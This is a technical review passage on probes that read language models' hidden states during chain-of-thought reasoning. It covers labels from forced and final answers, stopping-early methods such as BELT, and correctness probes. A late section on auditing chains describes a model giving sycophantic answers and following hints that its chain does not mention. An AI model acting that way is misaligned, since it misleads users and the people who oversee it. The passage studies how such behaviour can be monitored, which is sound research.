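A probe trained on forced answers can at best reproduce them, so the main reason to train one is to save compute. Forcing an answer before a 200-sentence chain begins and after each of its sentences takes 201 extra runs, while the probe reads hidden states that the model has already computed. The researcher needs to force answers only on the training chains, and can then use the probe on any number of new ones.

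In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) used a probe to score chains during reinforcement learning. To train models to stop writing once they had an answer, they gave no reward to chains in which the probe detected too much reasoning after that point. For programming problems, forcing answers would have required generating a program at each step and running it against tests. The probe scored a chain in about 0.3 seconds, using one pass through a fixed copy of the model.

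A probe can also take readings between cuts. This helps when the model reaches its answer in the middle of a long sentence, because forcing an answer at the end of the sentence is too late, and cutting in the middle may produce a strange prompt. But hidden states in the middle of a sentence differ from those at its end, so a probe trained only at sentence ends, like that of Scalena and colleagues, should be tested at other positions before anyone relies on its readings there.

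The most interesting advantage of a probe is that it doesn't interrupt the model. When a suffix forces an answer, the model may work out that answer only after the interruption. If a probe can predict the forced answer from the hidden states before the suffix, those states already contained information about it. The model still might not have decided by then, since the probe could be picking up the same clues in the text that the model later used to answer. But the prediction would be stronger evidence of an earlier decision than the forced answer alone.

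A probe's high agreement with forced answers doesn't show that those answers were right. Parekh and Goyal's probes reached AUROCs of 0.924 to 0.991 on held-out data, which means they predict the labels well. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that their own probes may inherit the biases of truncation.

To check their results independently of the probe, Parekh and Goyal had GPT-4.1 judge 100 programming chains from each model without seeing the probe's scores or the labels. It judged 49 percent of the chains faithful after ordinary training and 73 percent after training with the probe. This supports the claim that training with the probe made the chains more faithful, but GPT-4.1 assessed whole chains, so its ratings can't confirm that the labels marked the right step.

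### Which errors the probe inherits

Random errors in the labels do limited harm. Datta and colleagues counted brief flips, changes that reverse within a few sentences, in Qwen3-4B's chains and found an average of 2.02 on multiple-choice questions and 3.40 on numeric problems. If flips occur unpredictably, a probe trained on enough chains will average them out.

Smoothing also removes brief label changes, but it delays real ones. If a new answer has to last for three sentences, the first two sentences after a change keep the old label. Datta and colleagues need this delay because they monitor a chain as the model writes it. A researcher making training labels has the whole chain and can backdate the change to where it began.

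Systematic errors are worse, because the probe learns them. One source is text that affects the forced answer more than it affects the model's reasoning. When Zhou and colleagues inserted a false correction that named a wrong answer, 64.4 percent of the answers forced immediately afterwards repeated that wrong answer, but only 5.0 percent of the continuations ended with it. A probe trained on labels like these could learn to output the latest answer in the text, even if the model is about to reject it.

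The wording of the suffix also affects the labels. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) compares two suffixes at the same 46,360 cuts. Their overall accuracy differed by only 0.9 percentage points, but they often produced different answers early in the reasoning. A probe trained with one suffix may therefore learn what that suffix elicits. Where the two suffixes disagree, "no answer yet" is probably a better label than either answer.

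Mistakes in reading the answers can follow a pattern too. Jia and Mu checked 500 continuations and found 18 that their software had scored wrongly. In 15 of those, it had picked out a stray letter "A", which could easily happen because "A" is also an English word. A few such errors hardly affect average accuracy, but a probe could learn from them to associate certain phrases with the answer A.

The labelling rule can add errors. Parekh and Goyal mark every step after the first correct forced answer as unnecessary. If a model guesses among four options before working anything out, it will be right a quarter of the time, and in those cases the rule marks all the reasoning that follows as unnecessary. They could reduce these errors by requiring the answer to stay correct over several cuts.

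### A fair test of the two kinds of label

A good comparison would require training two otherwise identical probes on the same hidden states from the same chains, one on forced answers and one on final answers. Subhnil and colleagues used two probes on the same hidden states to compare failed chains that became unrecoverable partway through with failed chains that stayed recoverable. One probe gave the unrecoverable chain the higher score 76 percent of the time, while the other did so only 40 percent of the time. But the probes differed in their attention, step weights and training schedule as well as their labels, so the labels may not explain the reversal. Ni and colleagues train one probe on the correctness of both the current and final answers, which avoids such differences but doesn't show what each label contributes alone.

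The model should answer each question with its options in several orders, writing a new chain each time, to separate the content of an answer from its letter. Reordering doesn't remove the model's preference for a letter, as the Qwen1.5 experiment showed, and reasoning may not remove it either. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimates how strongly a model's choice depends on an option's position. For Qwen3-8B, the estimate changed from 0.305 without a chain to −1.141 with one. The preference grew stronger and reversed direction, so a correction measured without a chain would have made it worse.

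The researcher therefore also has to balance the labels at each position, by subsampling or by giving rare letters more weight. Balancing over the whole dataset isn't enough, because an excess of C after one sentence can cancel an excess of A after another. Weighting can't help where a letter never occurs, like A in the smallest Qwen1.5 model's answers without a chain of thought, so it is better to leave those positions out.

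The chains for a question, in every option order, should all go in the training set or all in the test set. Both probes need the same split, and each needs its own position baseline.

The decisive scores come from positions where the forced and final answers differ, since both labels give the same result everywhere else. Results there might look like this, with invented percentages:

| Trained on | Matches the forced answer | Matches the final answer |
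|---|---|---|
| hidden states, forced answers | 62 | 21 |
| hidden states, final answers | 34 | 45 |
| text only, forced answers | 58 | 22 |

The probe trained on forced answers matches them far more often than the final-answer probe does, but it has the advantage of having trained on the same kind of label. Scoring it against answers forced with a suffix it never trained on would make the test harder. The classifier in the last row, which reads only the text of the unfinished chain, comes within four points of the probe, so in this example most of what the probe predicts can be predicted from the text alone.

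Such a test needs more questions than most experiments have used. After smoothing, 33 percent of Qwen3-4B's multiple-choice chains in Datta and colleagues' data changed answer. At that rate, with one chain for each of 200 questions, only about 66 chains would change answer and count toward the test, and an accuracy near 50 percent would have a margin of error of 12 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 1,200 questions.

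## Which label suits which use of a probe?

Forced and final answers both name an option, such as B or C. Someone who wants to catch a model's mistakes, or stop it from writing more than it needs to, may not care which option it favours. They can train a probe directly on whether the answer is right or whether more reasoning would improve it.

### Labels for answers the model writes down

The ticket chain already contains an intermediate answer in "so B looks right", so a researcher can label that answer without cutting the chain or adding a suffix. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used labels of this kind to train probes on six reasoning models. They started a new chunk at each paragraph that contained a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then found any answer in each chunk and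 marked it right or wrong. They merged chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one.

If the ticket chain had a paragraph break before "Wait", it would give two chunks, with the answers B and C. Both would get the label "wrong" because the correct answer is D, so the labels would not show that the answer changed from B to C.

The probe reads the last layer's hidden state at the last token of a chunk and outputs the probability that the chunk's answer is right. The design allowed for a nonlinear layer, but a linear probe was often good enough. The table gives AUROCs for a distilled 8-billion-parameter model. KnowLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

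| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probes transfer well between GSM8K and MATH, but the ones trained on maths do poorly on logic puzzles. The AIME column is less reliable, since it comes from only 30 questions. The paper says that every probe scored above 0.7 on its own dataset, but the KnowLogic probe scored 0.67.

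Zhang and colleagues also measured calibration. They sorted the probe's outputs into bins by size and averaged the gap between the predicted and actual share of right answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, conf is the average output in the bin, and acc is the share of its answers that are right. If the probe outputs 0.8 for 100 answers and 70 of them are right, the gap for that bin is 0.1. The error ranged from 0.01 to 0.14, and 6 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset were at 0.1 or above, although the paper's summary gives the error as below 0.1. Calibration also transferred badly. Probes trained on the other datasets had errors of 0.25 to 0.31 on AIME.

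Zhang and colleagues claim that a probe can detect whether an answer will be right before the model writes it. To test this, they labeled every paragraph by whether the next stated answer was correct. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, the probe's accuracy peaked at 79 percent. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through a chunk, 10 points lower halfway and 5 points lower just before the end.

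About 77 percent of this model's stated answers on MATH were right, so a probe that always output "right" would have been about as accurate as the real one at its best. The real probe may still be useful, since its training gave extra weight to the rarer label, which can lower accuracy while making the probe better at spotting wrong answers. AUROC is the better measure here because it doesn't depend on how common right answers are, and it also rose as the model got closer to its answer.

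The probe can also stop a chain early. When the model stopped at the first answer with a probability above 0.85, it wrote 24 percent fewer tokens and got 88.2 percent of the MATH questions right, compared with 88.6 percent for full chains. A threshold of 0.9 reduced tokens by 19 percent with no loss of accuracy.

### Is the probe judging the answer or the question?

A probe could predict that an answer is right just by recognising an easy question. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) measured how well a probe can predict success before the model has written any reasoning. They trained a small neural network to predict, from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, whether the chain would end in the correct answer. They balanced the data so that half of the chains succeeded and guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. For comparison, they trained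 BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to make the same prediction from the text of the prompt.

| Model and problems | BERT, prompt only (%) | Probe, before the chain (%) | Probe, after the chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, algebra (AQuA) | 53.5 | 60.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, olympiad problems | 69.1 | 76.4 | 75.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school exams | 66.2 | 69.1 | 70.9 |
| Mistral-7B, algebra (AQuA) | 60.1 | 64.7 | 80.2 |
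| Mistral-7B, olympiad problems | 68.8 | 71.8 | 75.9 |
| Mistral-7B, school exams | 65.5 | 67.1 | 71.4 |

Afzal and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information about the coming calculation that BERT can't get from the text. The probe beat BERT every time, but only by 1.6 to 7.3 points, and a stronger text classifier might close that gap. On the olympiad and school problems, most of what the probe could predict was already available from the wording of the question.

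The most telling result is Llama's on olympiad problems, where the probe was about as accurate before the chain as after it. A probe that checked the model's reasoning should improve once there is reasoning to check, so this one was probably detecting how hard the problem was. The labels may have contributed to this, because Afzal and colleagues cut off every chain at 512 tokens and the olympiad chains averaged 402. Some chains probably counted as failures because they hit the limit, and a probe could predict that from any sign that a problem needs a long solution.

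The probes that judge stated answers could also be detecting only how difficult a question is. Zhang and colleagues found that using the probe to decide when to stop reasoning gave 87.4 percent accuracy, while stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5 percent for a similar number of tokens. But a probe that detected only difficulty could also improve on the fixed rule, by letting the model reason longer on hard questions.

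A stricter test would compare right and wrong answers within one chain. Suppose a longer version of the ticket chain reaches 245, then 216, then 221. A probe that detects only difficulty would give the three answers similar probabilities, while one that detects correctness would give 221 the highest.

### Four labels at every cut

A decision about when to stop also depends on whether the model would go on to correct a wrong answer or abandon a right one. Ni and colleagues therefore trained one probe to predict four outcomes, in a method called BELT. They split each chain into blocks at the blank lines and forced an answer after every fourth block. If $a_i$ is the forced answer at cut $i$, the labels are:

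- Now is 1 if the forced answer is correct, $a_i = a^*$.
- End is 1 if the final answer is correct, $a_T = a^*$.
- Later is 1 if any answer after this cut is correct, so $a_j = a^*$ for some $j > i$. This includes the final answer.
- Same is 1 if the forced answer matches the final answer, $a_i = a_T$, whether or not they are correct.

Suppose that a model's forced answers at three cuts are 12, 15 and 15, its final answer is 12, and the correct answer is 15. To compare the possible stopping points, Ni and colleagues define the utility of stopping as

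$$u_i = y_i - \lambda C_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $C_i$ is the number of tokens written, and $\lambda$ is the price of a token. With $\lambda = 2 \times 10^{-5}$, a correct answer is worth 50,000 tokens. The last column assumes that the cuts come after 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens and that the chain ends after 4,000.

| Point | Answer | Now | End | Later | Same | Utility of stopping |
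|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.02 |
| Cut 2 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Cut 3 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |
| End of chain | 12 | – | – | – | – | −0.08 |

At cut 1, Same is 1 even though the model then changes its answer twice, because the label doesn't depend on anything in between. Later falls to 0 at cut 3, where only the wrong final answer remains. The best place to stop is cut 2. A perfect final-answer probe would output 12 at every cut, so a rule that stopped the model and used the probe's answer would be wrong wherever it stopped.

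The labels overlap. If End is 1, so is Later. Same is 1 if the forced and final answers are both correct, and 0 if only one is. Same adds information only when both answers are wrong, because they may still differ.

Same is also useful for more than stopping. Wherever Same is 0, the final answer is the wrong label for the forced answer, so a probe for Same estimates how far to trust the final answer as a label at each position. Datta and colleagues trained their linear probe on this kind of target.

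Every label except End depends on forced answers at the cut or after it, which can be unreliable. Afzal and colleagues cut Llama's chains and added a suffix telling the model to stop and give the answer in two or three words if it already knew the answer. Even after 99 percent of the chain, the forced answer matched the final answer in only 57 of 100 olympiad problems, 81 algebra problems and 88 school problems. A different suffix might have worked better, but mismatches like these would appear as changes of mind under the Same label.

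### From four predictions to a decision to stop

BELT's probe is far larger than a linear one. For Qwen3-1.7B, it is a two-layer transformer with 16 million parameters that takes as input one layer's hidden states for every token so far. It condenses them into 768 numbers, from which it computes the four probabilities. Ni and colleagues then freeze the probe and fit a linear rule that decides whether to stop, using either the 768 numbers or the four probabilities. Only this rule depends on the price of a token, so the probe doesn't need retraining when the price changes.

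They also tried training the same probe directly to maximise utility, without the four labels. From random starting values, it learned either never to stop or always to stop. The reason is that the training signal at cut $k$ is multiplied by

$$S_k\,\pi_k\,(1-\pi_k)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the probability of stopping there and $S_k$ is the probability of getting that far. Once $\pi_k$ is close to 0 or 1, the product is close to 0, and training can hardly correct the mistake. The four labels avoid this because they give the probe an error to learn from at every cut, whatever the rule would have done.

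On average across five maths benchmarks that the probe had not trained on, BELT used 41 percent fewer tokens for Qwen3-1.7B and 51 percent fewer for OLMo-3-7B-Think, without loss of accuracy. OS-Pruner, an earlier method that trains a separate network for each weight placed on saving tokens, saved 26 and 46 percent, although its saving for Qwen3 varied widely between training runs. BELT's probes also worked on programming problems. For OLMo, they saved 30 percent of tokens on older problems and 44 percent on newer ones, with a loss of one percentage point in accuracy.

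Ni and colleagues used test results to choose the stopping rules for these comparisons, which could inflate the savings. When they chose the rules on half of the test questions and scored them on the other half, BELT's maths results changed by at most 0.8 percentage points, so this isn't a serious problem. The savings aren't directly comparable to those of Boppana and colleagues, whose final-answer probe stopped much larger models on multiple-choice questions.

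Ni and colleagues retrained the probe without some of the labels to find out which ones matter. The table gives average utility for the rule that uses the predicted probabilities, at three of their five token prices.

| Labels in training | $\lambda = 2\times10^{-6}$ | $\lambda = 2\times10^{-5}$ | $\lambda = 5\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now, End | 0.7451 | 0.6586 | 0.5820 |
| Now, End, Later | 0.7448 | 0.6585 | 0.5853 |
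| Now, End, Same | 0.7459 | 0.6648 | 0.5882 |
| all four | 0.7454 | 0.6660 | 0.5851 |

The differences are small. At the middle token penalty, going from two labels to four raises utility from 0.6586 to 0.6660, which is equivalent to 0.74 more correct answers per 100 questions or 370 fewer tokens per question. Most of the gain comes from Same, which helps at every penalty when added to Now and End. Later makes almost no difference to utility except at the highest penalty, where it helps without Same but hurts with it. But when accuracy has to stay within a fixed limit, adding Later to Now and End saves a further 1.7 to 2.0 percentage points of tokens.

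Whether a probe is trained on outcomes seems to matter more than which set of labels it uses. At the middle price, a linear rule fitted to the model's raw hidden states had a utility of 0.647, a linear probe trained on the four labels had 0.658, and the full BELT probe had 0.669.

### A decision to stop isn't a decision on an answer

BELT's results measure how well the probe decides when to stop, not whether its outputs reflect the answer the model currently favours. The fitted rules show why the two can differ. When token use is heavily penalised, the rule gives End a negative weight, so it is more likely to stop when the final answer will probably be wrong. This makes sense for saving tokens, because finishing such a chain gains little. But the model may have no answer when the rule stops it.

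The labels don't separate that case either. If the model returns something other than a whole number when forced to answer, both Now and Same are 0, as they would be for a wrong answer that the model later changes. Ni and colleagues sample each forced answer once, with some randomness, so if the model could give either 12 or 15, the label depends on which one was sampled. On the maths benchmarks, 10.4 percent of Qwen's chains ended without a readable final answer, so Ni and colleagues also used a suffix to ask for one.

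These problems matter less for a probe that decides when to stop reasoning. If the model can't give a usable answer at some point, for whatever reason, stopping there would be a mistake.

### Probes against text readers on hard tasks

A probe is worth training only if reading the chain isn't enough. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues put together nine tasks on which GPT-5.2, a strong text reader, struggled with unfamiliar data. They compared GPT-5.2 with three kinds of probe and a simple classifier based on word frequencies. On seven of the tasks, the score is the share of positive cases a method classifies correctly multiplied by the share of negative cases it classifies correctly. Random guessing scores 0.25, and always answering "yes" scores 0.

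No method was best across all nine tasks. The probes or the word-frequency classifier beat GPT-5.2 on six of them, but they had hundreds or thousands of training examples, while GPT-5.2 had a handful at most. The word-frequency classifier was among the best methods on unfamiliar data, so a probe that beats a language model may still be relying on cues in the wording.

The probes did best at predicting whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. On unfamiliar data, their AUROCs were above 0.90. GPT-5.2 predicted a stop at least 93 percent of the time, although the true rate was 50 percent. To label the test cases, Ivanova and colleagues sampled 50 continuations from each cut and kept only the cuts where at least 45 agreed. They argue that a single continuation is an unreliable label, and the same argument applies to a final answer taken from a single chain. However,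 their filter removes the cuts where the model could still either stop or continue.

Another task was to predict how undecided the model was partway through a multiple-choice question. The label was the entropy of the forced answer's probabilities, which is 0 when the model is certain and about 1.39 when four options are equally likely. On questions like those in its training set, an attention probe explained 42 percent of the variation and GPT-5.2 explained 25 percent. On other datasets, both did worse than always guessing the average. Ivanova and colleagues suspect that the probes detect relative confidence but put it on the wrong scale, because typical entropy differs greatly between datasets.

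They also tested how much these labels depend on the suffix, using five wordings on five questions. The average rank correlation between two wordings was 0.62. They call this broadly robust, but it means a different suffix would often change which sentences seem most uncertain.

### Labels for auditing a chain

Two of the tasks concern whether a chain leaves out what drove the answer. In one, Qwen3-32B judges whether the author of a Reddit post was in the wrong, and the prompt sometimes includes the user's opinion. Ivanova and colleagues sampled 50 chains with the opinion and 50 without it. If the opinion raised agreement with the user by more than 30 percentage points, they labelled the chains whose answers matched the user's opinion as sycophantic. The label comes from comparing two prompts, so it doesn't depend on a forced answer or on whether the chain mentions the opinion's influence.

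The sycophancy label describes the question more than the individual chain. Suppose that 10 percent of chains give the user's answer when the prompt leaves out the user's opinion, and 45 percent do when the prompt includes it. About 10 of every 45 chains labelled sycophantic would have given that answer anyway. Ivanova and colleagues adjust their scores for this, but a probe still trains on the uncorrected labels.

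On similar posts, a linear probe scored 0.81 and GPT-5.2, given a few examples, scored 0.83. Both fell to about chance when the task was instead to judge whether comments were sarcastic. A baseline that used only the entropy of the forced answers reached an AUROC of 0.83, so a probe could do well by detecting that the model was unsure, without detecting the user's influence.

The other task replaced the user's opinion with a hint from a "Stanford professor" that always pointed to the correct answer. On familiar data, GPT-5.2 scored 0.77 and the probes scored 0.60 to 0.66. On everyday physical questions, the attention probe did best with 0.67, while GPT-5.2 without examples fell to 0.46. There were only 20 of these physical questions, so the reversal needs to be replicated.

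### Matching the label to the purpose

The choice of label hardly matters when the model starts with the right answer and keeps it. In other chains, each label suits a different purpose and has its own weakness.

| Purpose | Label | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking the current answer | the forced answer at each cut, with a separate label for "no answer yet" | The suffix can produce an answer that the model didn't have before the cut. |
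| Forecasting the end | the final answer, or the share of sampled continuations that end in each answer | The forecast differs from the current answer wherever the model usually changes its mind. |
| Stopping early | Now, End, Later and Same, or the stage labels of Scalena and colleagues | A signal to stop can mean that the question is hopeless, or that the model has only stated an answer. |
| Detecting errors | whether each stated answer is correct | The probe can score well by recognising hard questions. |
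| Auditing the text | whether adding a hint or an opinion to the prompt changes the answer | The probe can detect uncertainty instead of influence. |
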